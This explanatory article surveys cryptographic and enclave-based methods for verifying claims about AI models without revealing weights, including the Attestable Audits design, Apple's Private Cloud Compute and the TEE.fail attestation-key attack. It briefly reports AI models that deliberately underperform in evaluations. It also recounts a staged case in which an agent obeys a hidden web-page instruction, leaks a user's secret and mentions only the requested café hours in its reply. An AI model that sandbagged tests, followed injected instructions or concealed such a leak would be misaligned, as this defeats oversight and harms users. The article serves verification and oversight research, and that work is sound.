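# Privacy-preserving verification of AI model properties without revealing weights

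## The claims, the secrets and the tools

Privacy-preserving verification of AI models is a family of techniques for checking claims about a model without obtaining a copy of it. The owner usually withholds the weights, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, determine what the model computes. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it or pass it on, so most leading developers guard them closely. These developers also make public claims about their models, for instance that a model refuses dangerous requests or was not trained on customer data, and users, insurers and regulators have to decide how far to believe them. The techniques come from computer security and cryptography, and some of the ideas are decades older than the models researchers now apply them to.

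A developer might claim that the model behind its service scored 94 percent on a safety test. The party making the claim, usually the developer, is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. A verifier with the weights on its own machines could run the test and compare the scores, but without them it has to rely on the developer's word or on a query interface that the developer operates. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the leading AI companies. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust firms that assess themselves, given the record of self-assessment in other industries, and that public information rarely discloses the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

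### Why both sides keep secrets

Developers refuse to give testers their weights, for reasons that are hard to dismiss. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that weights cost tens of millions of dollars to train (a 2024 estimate, probably low by now), that a thief could copy them, and that worry about misuse and national security is growing. Developers also hold versions of their models without safety training, which answer harmful requests, and evaluators need these versions to measure the upper limit of a dangerous ability. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights unencrypted so that a benchmark could stay secret.

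The evaluator needs to keep the test itself secret. Once a developer has seen the test items, those items can end up in the next round of training, by design or by accident, and the score then partly measures memorization. Trask and colleagues cite earlier work that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. A test run through the developer's own interface sends every item to the developer in plain text. Some developers offer not to log queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could confirm this. For this reason, the maintainers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's model o3 on a "semi-private" set and not on their fully held-out puzzles. Another reason for secrecy is that some items, such as those on cyberattacks, are dangerous in themselves.

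Knowing how a test works can compromise it as much as knowing the test items. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect official tests, and adjusted the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place, and it controls the system throughout.

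They put the conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem when either $P_M \cap R_E$ or $P_E \cap R_M$ is non-empty, and a *mutual* privacy problem when both are. Weights, training data and the exact model version all fall in $P_M \cap R_E$. Test items can fall in $P_E \cap R_M$ even though the owner has no direct need to read them. The owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and keeping its own systems secure, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the test items.

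Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to so much secrecy. The first is that a test only its author can inspect may be a bad test. The second comes from Anthropic staff, who wrote after the organisation now called METR had audited one of their models that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had they known the approach in advance. Bucknall and colleagues propose accrediting evaluators and letting information flow more freely from developer to evaluator, and they accept that evaluators will then sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. That duplication seems acceptable in a final check on a public claim, because the point of such a check is its independence. It is less obviously acceptable in tests during development, which are meant to find faults quickly.

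### Five questions

Anyone who wants to rely on a claim like the one about test Y, whatever technique stands behind it, needs an answer to five questions:

1. Which weights produced the result?
2. Which computation ran, on which inputs?
3. Whose word guarantees it?
4. Are the same weights and settings serving users?
5. Does the result support the claim drawn from it?

One model name can cover many weight files, so the name does not identify which weights produced a score. Trask and colleagues mention a leading developer that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. Even if the published score is accurate, a reader who assumes it came from a single attempt is mistaken.

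The computation includes the prompts in test Y, the standing instructions given to the model, the way the software picks each next word, the amount of reasoning allowed and the method of grading. Changing any of these can change the score. Every technique's guarantee depends on trusting something, whether the developer, a chip maker, an accredited tester or a mathematical assumption, and it is useful to know which.

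The served model can differ from the tested model without any deceit. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, measured a preview of o3 at 76 percent with low computing effort and 88 percent with high. The o3 that OpenAI later released reached 41 percent on low and 53 percent on medium, as The Decoder reported, and OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was a different one. The 88 and 53 percent scores are not quite comparable because they come from different effort settings. Had OpenAI not disclosed the change, a tester could not have told from the lower scores whether the weights or the settings had changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them.

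The last of the five questions differs from the others because an honest test may still be misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with a cryptographically certified score on a test set known to its developer can do far worse on fresh data of the same kind.

### Hashes and commitments

The tools all start by identifying a model without revealing it. A hash function does this by turning a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single weight gives an unrelated one, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is infeasible.

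A bare hash does leak a little. Someone who suspects that a supposedly proprietary model is really a free public one can hash the public file and compare. A commitment closes this hole by mixing in a random string. In the notation of Luck and colleagues, the developer computes

$$com = \text{Commit}(m;\rho)$$

where $m$ is the message (here the weights) and $\rho$ the random string, and publishes only $com$. The scheme must be *hiding*, meaning that $com$ reveals nothing about $m$, and *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same $com$ to a different message $m'$.

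Suppose a developer commits to model A in March and publishes the value 3fa9… An evaluator tests the model and signs a statement that the model behind 3fa9… scored 94 percent on test Y. In May, to save money, the developer quietly replaces it with model B, which would have scored 71, and keeps the service's name and interface the same. If every answer to a user must come with evidence tied to a commitment, the developer has three options, and none hides the swap. It can issue honest evidence for B, but that evidence will carry a different value, say 81d0…, and anyone comparing the two values will see the mismatch. It can try to pass B off as the model behind 3fa9…, but it would need a random string $\rho'$ such that $\text{Commit}(B;\rho')$ equals 3fa9…, which the binding property rules out. Or it can send no evidence, and users can see that it is missing.

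A published commitment can't expose cheating unless something compares it with the weights that are actually running. That comparison must not reveal the weights to the person who asks for it. Enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted recomputation are three ways to do this.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory is encrypted and inaccessible even to the machine's operator. Confidential computing is the industry term for using enclaves to protect data while a program processes it.

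The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key for the enclave's memory and destroys it when the enclave stops, so an operator who reads out the memory finds only scrambled data. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting list of hashes. This signed statement, called a remote attestation, identifies the software the enclave has loaded. The verifier supplies a random number that must appear in the statement, to show that the statement is fresh. It then uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The verifier sends confidential data only after these checks pass, over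 a channel whose key also appears in the signed statement.

The best source for the expected hashes is a reproducible build, meaning software that anyone can rebuild from its source code to get a bit-for-bit identical copy. Without one, an attestation shows that some fixed program is running but not which one. A program with a matching hash can still be unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip had signed the hashes. The guarantee depends on every layer of the trusted computing base, from the chip's firmware to the application, and a flaw in any of them can break it.

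Such a machine allows a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer and the evaluator keep their secrets from each other. Both check the attestation, then the developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the test, and only the agreed result comes out. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used the old public model GPT-2 as a stand-in. The enclave issued certificates that it had run only code approved by both sides. Trask and colleagues have since run the procedure on a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Beers and Toner described protection against swapping the audited model for an unaudited one as a future feature. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) added this protection in *Attestable Audits* by using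 a second enclave to answer users. This enclave hashes the weights that the developer loads and aborts if they do not match the audited ones.

Enclaves add little overhead to running a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, puts the overhead on Nvidia's confidential-computing chips at under 7 percent for a language model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

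The drawback of enclaves is the trust they require. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider would have to collude to break the guarantees. Allen and colleagues are less confident, pointing out that designers built enclaves to resist attackers who control the software, and that the server versions gave up some physical protection to handle large memories. Researchers have since exploited that weakness by tapping the memory connection. Whoever runs the building must therefore keep attackers away from the machine, but that party may itself have a motive to cheat. An enclave in an independent data centre is therefore better evidence about a developer than the same enclave in the developer's own data centre.

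### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. The prover and verifier share a public statement, and the prover alone holds a secret, called the witness, that makes the statement true. For the claim about test Y, the public part consists of the commitment $com$, the test $D$ and the score $s$. The prover shows that it knows weights $\theta$ and a random string $\rho$ such that

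$$\text{Commit}(\theta;\rho) = com \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(\theta, D) = s.$$

An honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness), a false statement passes only with negligible probability (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing else about $\theta$.

The same construction works for a single answer. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the provider publishes a hash of the weights once, then returns each answer with a proof, which the user checks against the hash. The proof is usually a zk-SNARK, which is short and quick to check, and needs no back-and-forth.

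A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics and correct code, whereas an enclave relies on an honest manufacturer and the physical security of the site where it runs. The mathematics depends on problems that cryptographers believe nobody can solve in practice. The code deserves more suspicion than it tends to get, because a program must translate the model into equations before anyone can prove anything about it, and a mistake in that translation can let a false statement pass even if the mathematics is sound.

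Proofs have two drawbacks for this purpose. The first is computational overhead, which *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of what AI vendors offer for governance, puts at orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable for frontier models. None of the four vendors it examined sells proofs of this kind. The second is that whoever constructs the proof must hold all the secret data in readable form, as Allen and colleagues note, so a developer who proves a score must see the test items. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats only the weights as secret and the test data as public, which means proofs of this design do not protect an evaluator's secret test items.

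### Recomputation, and two tools that matter less

The simplest method is to have someone both sides trust rerun the computation. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each party only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer must still give an outsider the weights and some control over the evaluation, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to be politically difficult. The public also has to believe the intermediary.

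Homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted data. It has a very high overhead and, as Peng and colleagues point out, does not by itself show that the provider ran the right computation. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. The leading system takes about five minutes per token (roughly a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to a figure that Allen and colleagues cite.

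### Three kinds of claim

How much these tools can verify depends on what the developer claims. "This model scored 94 percent on test Y" is a claim about one finite computation, so an enclave or a proof can in principle settle it completely. Peng and colleagues divide the field into verifiable inference, testing and training, and the first two deal with claims of this kind.

Verifiable training addresses claims about a model's history, such as "We trained this model on dataset D by procedure P." Such a claim also concerns a finite computation, but a far longer one. An added difficulty is that the finished weights contain no readable record of how they were produced, so the evidence usually must be gathered during training.

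"This model does not help people build weapons" is a claim about behaviour in general. It covers inputs that nobody has tested, and there are too many to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. There is also no agreed formula for "help" that one could write into a proof. Peng and colleagues have no category for such claims, and it is hard to see how they could.

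A test can give a statistical bound. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use produce no failure, the failure rate on such prompts is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. A service answering a million prompts a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily, and the bound does not cover prompts chosen by someone looking for a failure. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and an enclave would certify such a model's score just as it would any other.

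## Attestable Audits: tying an audit score to the model that answers users

A double-blind evaluation, such as the one Trask and colleagues ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, produces a signed score for one set of weights. Someone who uses the service a week later cannot tell from that score whether the same weights are answering. "Attestable Audits", by Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, presents the clearest design for connecting the score to the live model. Both the audit and the live service run inside enclaves, and the chip signs a statement with every answer.

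Attestable Audits describes a scheme with four parties. The model provider holds the weights. The auditor holds the test code and test items, and shows them only to a regulator, who must agree that the test is reasonable. The user sees neither the weights nor the test, and wants to know which model is answering. The parties all have to trust the company that made the secure hardware but not the company that runs the machines, though in the prototype Amazon is both.

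### Three protocols

Each protocol starts with a remote attestation, in which the chip signs the hashes of a public software image together with the enclave's fresh public key. A party sending a secret first checks this signed statement, then encrypts the secret under a one-time key that only that enclave can recover, and uploads it. Parties always send weights and test items this way, never as part of the image, because the image must stay public. The enclave hashes the weights and test items when they arrive.

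The first protocol, which is optional, prepares a smaller copy of the model. The provider uploads the full model $M$, and the enclave quantizes it to get $M_q$, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. The enclave then hashes both versions, the chip signs the pair of hashes, and the enclave returns $M_q$ to the provider in encrypted form. The signed statement, $A_{M \to M_q}$, goes into a public log. It is evidence that the file with the second hash was produced from the file with the first hash by a known procedure. Schnabl and colleagues included this step because some enclaves are too small to hold a full model during an audit.

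In the second protocol, the provider uploads $M_q$ and the auditor uploads its code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code from either side cannot tamper with the enclave's logic. It releases only a single aggregate result $R$, which also protects the weights, since an auditor's program with unrestricted output could print the model. The enclave then publishes $R$ with a signed statement and shuts down. In the paper's text, the signature binds $R$ to the hashes of the model and the test, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and releases $R$ beside them. That would let someone change the score on its way to the log, so a real implementation should follow the text.

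The third protocol serves users. A new enclave downloads the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own opening attestation, so before typing anything, a user can see which audit the service is tied to. The provider loads the weights, and the enclave hashes them and compares the result with the hash in the log. It shuts down if the two differ and otherwise starts accepting prompts.

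### What one receipt binds

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and the model replies that any dose is fine. The enclave sends back this answer, encrypted to the user, along with a signed receipt covering

$$\text{HASH}(M)\;\|\;p\;\|\;x\;\|\;R$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $x$ the answer, $R$ the audit result, and the bars mean that the chip signs all four as one string. The user's software checks the signature, confirms that the enclave was running the public image, and looks up the model's hash in the log.

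If the provider had changed the answer in transit, $x$ would no longer match the signature. If it had loaded a cheaper model, the enclave would have shut down before answering. Because this answer is dangerous, the user can take the receipt to the regulator, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, to show that the audit missed something. The provider cannot dismiss it as a doctored screenshot. Rerunning the prompt might not reproduce the answer, because the software picks words partly at random, but the receipt shows that the audited model gave it once.

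The receipt is less useful to a user deciding whether to believe the answer. If $R$ is a rate of toxic language, it can be accurate and still have no bearing on whether medical advice is correct. The user cannot inspect the test, so they rely on the regulator to find out what it covered.

### The log behind the receipt

A transparency log, the public record that holds these statements, usually stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value remains. Altering or deleting any old entry changes that value. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes.

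*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an operator can still cheat. The operator can show different histories to different readers (a split view) or replay an older, once-valid version (a rollback). Detecting either requires outsiders, such as readers who compare what they were shown.

A dishonest operator cannot invent a good audit score, because a chip signs every score, but it can hide a bad one. Suppose a second audit of the same weights uses a harder test and finds five times as many toxic answers. If the serving enclave sees only the older log, the enclave's receipts will keep citing the first result. Schnabl and colleagues leave protection against replay of old logs out of their printed protocols, but note that a real deployment would need it.

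Shiina and colleagues built CORDE, a system that addresses the split view. It runs the log in a separate enclave, which generates a key pair when it starts. Each enclave that runs the model is tied to that one public key, and users check the key before they send data and again when they read the log. CORDE records each piece of user data that leaves the model's enclave, with its recipient and the stated reason, but the same binding should work for audit scores, provided that auditors and users all check for the same key. On a benchmark of agents that make many calls to outside services, writing each record before the data left added only 0.44 percent to the time per task.

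A score that never reaches the log is harder to deal with. Enclaves send everything through the host machine, so whoever controls the host can cut the connection after a disappointing run. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication. The auditor has to upload its test again for each run, so it could count the runs that produced nothing and would probably notice the missing scores, but a user reading the log could not detect them.

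### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, quantized to 4 bits per weight. They took 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages from real users, a few of which try to provoke harmful output). They then ran the same prompts without an enclave, on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor (GPU).

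| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

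At 1.84 tokens a second, a 400-token reply takes more than three and a half minutes. The enclave causes little of this delay, since it was only about 10 percent slower than a plain processor with the same number of cores. Its price per token is more than double because the enclave needs a larger machine and has to leave part of that machine to the host.

Schnabl and colleagues conclude that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much to run as GPU inference. In their table, however, that is the ratio between a plain CPU and the GPU ($2.61 to $0.12), and the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. These figures exclude the time needed to copy the model into the enclave, which can be up to two minutes. The design gives each user session a fresh enclave so that no trace of earlier prompts remains, which means a service that followed it exactly would have this delay at the start of every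 conversation.

Most of this expense should disappear with enclaves that include a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues guess that the overhead would then be about fivefold, which looks pessimistic. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that computation inside the GPU had minimal overhead and that the bottleneck was moving data between the GPU and the CPU. Several of them work for Phala Network, whose cloud service runs on enclaves, but the survey by Allen and colleagues also puts the overhead below 10%. Model size was a firmer limit in 2025, because protected GPUs could not yet work together on one model, according to Schnabl and colleagues.

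Three of the four columns of scores come from the same 4-bit model, but its MMLU accuracy ranges from 48.6 to 52.6 percent because the software picks words partly at random and a 500-question test has a margin of error of about four points either way. The GPU's lead is larger than that, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to higher precision and a difference in context size, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Excluding replies that the grading program could not parse raises the enclave's accuracy to 57.4 percent, so many of the lost points came from replies that weren't in the required format.

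### Auditing one copy and serving another

The preparation step lets a provider audit the small copy $M_q$ and then serve the full model $M$. The serving enclave accepts $M$ because its hash appears in the signed pair. The user's receipt then shows the hash of $M$ next to a score that the auditor measured on $M_q$. Every signature is valid even though nobody has tested $M$ itself. The statement $A_{M \to M_q}$ establishes that the copy came from $M$, but not that the two behave alike.

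Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of $M_q$ as a valid approximation. To look for differences, they compared 2-, 4- and 8-bit versions of the model outside the enclave. Counting only replies the grader could read, accuracy on MMLU was 56.2 percent at 4 bits and 57.5 percent at 8 bits. Out of 500 answers from each version, 10 were toxic at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. They suggest from these counts that even aggressive quantization may hardly affect toxicity.

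That may well be right for this model, but the counts are too small to be strong evidence. Twelve toxic answers in 500 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 1.2 and 4.2 percent. Only a reported 1.78 percent of the ToxicChat messages, or about nine in a sample of 500, are attempts to break the model's safeguards, and a safety regulator would care about those most. The comparison also goes no higher than 8 bits. The only full-precision run was on the GPU, which gave 13 toxic answers against the enclave's 12, and it also used a different context size.

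The approximation is weaker still against a dishonest provider, who chooses $M$ and can therefore look for weights that would fail the audit at full precision but pass it once rounded. The enclave would quantize such a model correctly and sign the result. How hard it would be to build one for a given behaviour has to be found by experiment, and tests of an untampered Llama don't measure it. The provider can avoid the problem by serving $M_q$, which the third protocol allows, or the auditor can avoid it by testing $M$ in an enclave large enough to hold it. A regulator ought to insist on one or the other.

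### Composing the steps: Cove

Schnabl and colleagues designed their three protocols for one arrangement of parties. Adding a second auditor, or using test data from a hospital that trusts neither the auditor nor the provider, requires a new protocol and a new security argument. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces these custom designs with reusable attested steps that users can combine.

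In the Cambridge design, the first protocol yields a signed statement that ends in the hash of $M_q$, and the second yields one that begins with the same hash, so a verifier who holds both can join them. *Cove* generalizes this to workflows with many stages and many parties, each of which may hold weights, code or data that it will not show the others. It expresses three applications in this form: inference backed by an attested capability result, benchmarks on confidential data, and two-sided verification of capabilities. *Cove* demonstrates the benchmark workflow from end to end on Intel's enclave technology, TDX, and releases the code. This shows that the more general framework can support the kind of audit Schnabl and colleagues had already run.

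Protecting the parties from each other is harder than protecting them from the host. A standard confidential virtual machine, the type of enclave that runs a whole operating system, hides its contents from the cloud company but assumes that the parties whose code runs inside trust one another, according to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026). An auditor's program in such a machine could read the provider's weights unless something else stopped it. *2cVM* proposes putting each party's code in a separate sandbox and listing the parties, the permitted data channels and the permitted outputs in a manifest. The manifest is part of the attestation, and nobody can change it while the machine runs. The added running time ranged from negligible to about 100%, depending on how a program used memory. The parties could instead use separate enclaves, but current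 enclaves give little support for secure communication between components, according to *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026).

Composition also adds components that must be sound. The *Cove* demonstration runs on dstack, Phala's software for placing ordinary applications in enclaves, so a flaw in dstack could undermine any audit that runs on it. Two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity (2025) spent about three weeks reviewing parts of dstack, and Phala addressed their findings in a later version. The review offers some reassurance, but it covers only the code as it stood in one month of 2025.

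### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Publishing software hashes and having users' devices check them already works on a very large scale. When an iPhone or Mac needs a bigger model than it can run itself, it sends the request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC). *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple's first account of the design, describes how Apple records the hashes of all code that runs on its servers in an append-only public log. Before sending a request, the device obtains an attestation from each candidate server. It encrypts the request only to servers whose hashes match an entry in the log, so a server running unlisted software can't read it. The device does this check automatically, which is an advantage over the Cambridge design, where the protection depends on someone verifying a receipt.

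Researchers can download the software and look for faults, but Apple gives itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the corresponding files. Schnabl and colleagues say that anyone can rebuild their public software image, as with Apple's, but this overstates how open Apple's software is. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, report that there are no reproducible builds, so researchers have to take the compiled programs apart. They did this on the device side, experimented with the servers, and found behaviour that differed from the documentation. The servers accepted supposedly one-time access tokens two to five times and skipped a signature check that is present in Apple's published source code. Neither fault exposed anyone's prompts by itself, but both show that a running system can behave differently from its published source.

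Apple guarantees that its servers use a user's data only for the request, keep none of it and hide it even from Apple's staff. These guarantees do not cover the quality or safety of the answers. Apple protects both the code and the model files against tampering, but the log it describes does not attach test results to any model. Outside auditors examine how Apple provisions and protects the servers, but Apple states that the auditors give no assurance about the performance or integrity of its AI services.

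Anyone who wants to know how the model behaves therefore has to test it, and Apple offers no interface for that. Dittmar and colleagues built one by working around restrictions on a Mac. The model scored somewhat below Apple's official figure on MMLU, and it leaned differently from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on moral dilemmas. Judging by its answers, it also appeared to be the same model from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January. If the device had received a receipt with the model's hash, it could have checked this directly.

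In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs in their protected modes. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026), a cryptographically tamper-resistant, append-only ledger lists every piece of Google hardware in the fleet, and attestation for the components that could leak user data relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also exposes the weights and the test to more risk, since breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to leak both.

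The expansion shows that attested inference on commercial GPUs has moved beyond prototypes. Apple could in principle add an audit entry for each model and have its devices refuse any server whose weights lack one, but it has not announced such a plan.

### Behaviour that the hash does not fix

Even when every check passes, a model's answers depend on more than its weights. Most services put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's message. Schnabl and colleagues used a different one for each benchmark, and the one for ToxicChat told the model to be a helpful assistant. A company could serve the same weights with instructions to play a character who never refuses, and the hash and the score on the receipt would stay the same. Sampling settings pose the same problem to a lesser degree.

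This omission is fairly easy to repair. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The record covers the prompt template and the scoring rubric as well as the model and the applicant's document. Bicakci adds that Microsoft's confidential inference service already publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. A chatbot's receipt could also cover the system prompt, but the audit would have to use the same prompt, and the provider would need a new audit whenever it changed the wording.

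Tools are harder, because their output comes from outside and changes from day to day. Shiina and colleagues staged an example with invented data. A user told an agent running in an enclave a secret and asked it not to pass the secret on, then later asked for a café's opening hours. The web page the agent fetched contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to a certain address. The agent obeyed, and its reply to the user mentioned only the opening hours. A receipt of the Cambridge kind would have been valid in every field without showing the leak. CORDE's log records outgoing data, so it would have exposed the leak afterwards but not prevented it.

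Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, changes the weights and therefore the hash. An enclave that accepts only the audited hash will reject every fine-tuned variant, including harmless ones, and a provider with hundreds of business customers may have hundreds of variants. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the preparation step could also cover fine-tuning and produce a signed statement that variant $M'$ came from the audited model $M$. The objection to the quantized copy applies more strongly here, because fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour and can remove a refusal that the audit measured. Each variant would need its own score, or at least a rerun of the safety tests.

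The hash check protects only people whose requests reach the enclave. A provider could run the audited model there for regulators and cautious customers, and answer everyone else from ordinary servers under the same product name. If the enclave costs 48 times as much, the provider would have a strong reason to do this. Even with cheap GPU enclaves, it might want to keep the freedom to change models without notice. Apple avoids this problem by building its devices to refuse servers that fail the check, which it can do because it makes both the phone and the service. A web browser doesn't do this for someone using a chatbot. Unless the browser or the law requires a receipt, evidence about which model answers that person has to come from testing the service from outside or recomputing some of its answers.

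## Whether an enclave's signature can be trusted

A receipt from the Cambridge design, or an attestation from one of Apple's servers, can be trusted only if the key that signed it has stayed secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, named for the abbreviation of "trusted execution environment". With physical access to the machines and equipment costing under $1,000, they extracted keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD servers, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The keys from Intel's servers included attestation keys, which sign an enclave's reports. The attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation for GPUs, because a protected GPU relies on an enclave in the CPU beside it. The Hacker News (2025) reported at the time that there was no evidence of anyone using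 the attack outside the laboratory.

### What a stolen key can sign

Suppose a developer's model would score 71 percent on test Y, and the developer has stolen the attestation key of one genuine server. The evaluator sends a random number and waits for a signed statement. Without running the approved audit software, the developer writes a statement containing that software's public hash, the random number and an encryption key of its own, and signs it with the stolen key. The evaluator's software finds a valid manufacturer's certificate, the expected hash and the fresh number, so it encrypts the test items and sends them. The developer reads the items, then signs a second statement saying that the model scored 94 percent.

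The researchers forged an Intel report with nonsense software hashes, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on enclaves. A transparency log would not have helped, because it would have recorded the forged report like any other.

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that a verifier cannot know whether a report was signed with a compromised key, and calls the result "Break Once, Run Everywhere". If the verifier accepts a signature from any genuine chip, an attacker can forge an audit report using the key from a chip kept elsewhere, and guards around the official data centre cannot prevent this.

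In the example, secrecy failed when the developer read the test items, and integrity failed when the evaluator accepted a false score. Either failure can happen alone. A thief can copy the weights out of an enclave without affecting the accuracy of any published score, and a forger can invent a score without learning any secrets. A loss of integrity is easier to repair than a loss of secrecy. An evaluator who suspects a false score can run the test again on other machines, but nobody can recall leaked weights, and leaked test items are useless for any later audit of the same developer.

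### Customers and regulators

Intel and AMD both regard attacks of this kind as outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the finding does not change its earlier position on physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because the attack is outside its threat model.

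Their position makes sense for the usual customer, a company that rents a server from a cloud provider and fears remote attacks by a dishonest administrator or another tenant on the same machine. The large cloud companies protect their buildings with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and a provider caught stealing from one customer could lose the others.

A regulator checking a developer's claim has a different problem, because the developer may have physical access to the hardware. A developer that owns its servers can take one off the rack at any time, and it gains directly from a better score. Renting the machines from a cloud company helps only if that company is independent of the developer. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite trial, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud.

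Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. Rob Stubbs replied in a comment that a processor can hardly protect a whole computer from physical attack. He said this would take anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, the dedicated devices organisations use to guard their most valuable keys. Stubbs is probably right about today's chips, so the regulator's problem remains unsolved.

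The manufacturers have shifted a little in practice. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw in its enclaves, reported by researchers, that requires physical access to exploit. AMD again called the flaw out of scope, but released firmware fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. In a note on two earlier physical attacks, Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected, and says that owners can show which machines they control. This advice is useful, but it leaves the verifier to deal with physical security.

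Some attacks do not require physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports using software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret behind the attestation keys on an older AMD server chip. Manufacturers can usually patch software flaws, but according to *Physical integrity*, they cannot patch the weakness behind TEE.fail in chips they have already sold.

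### An assessment for AI governance

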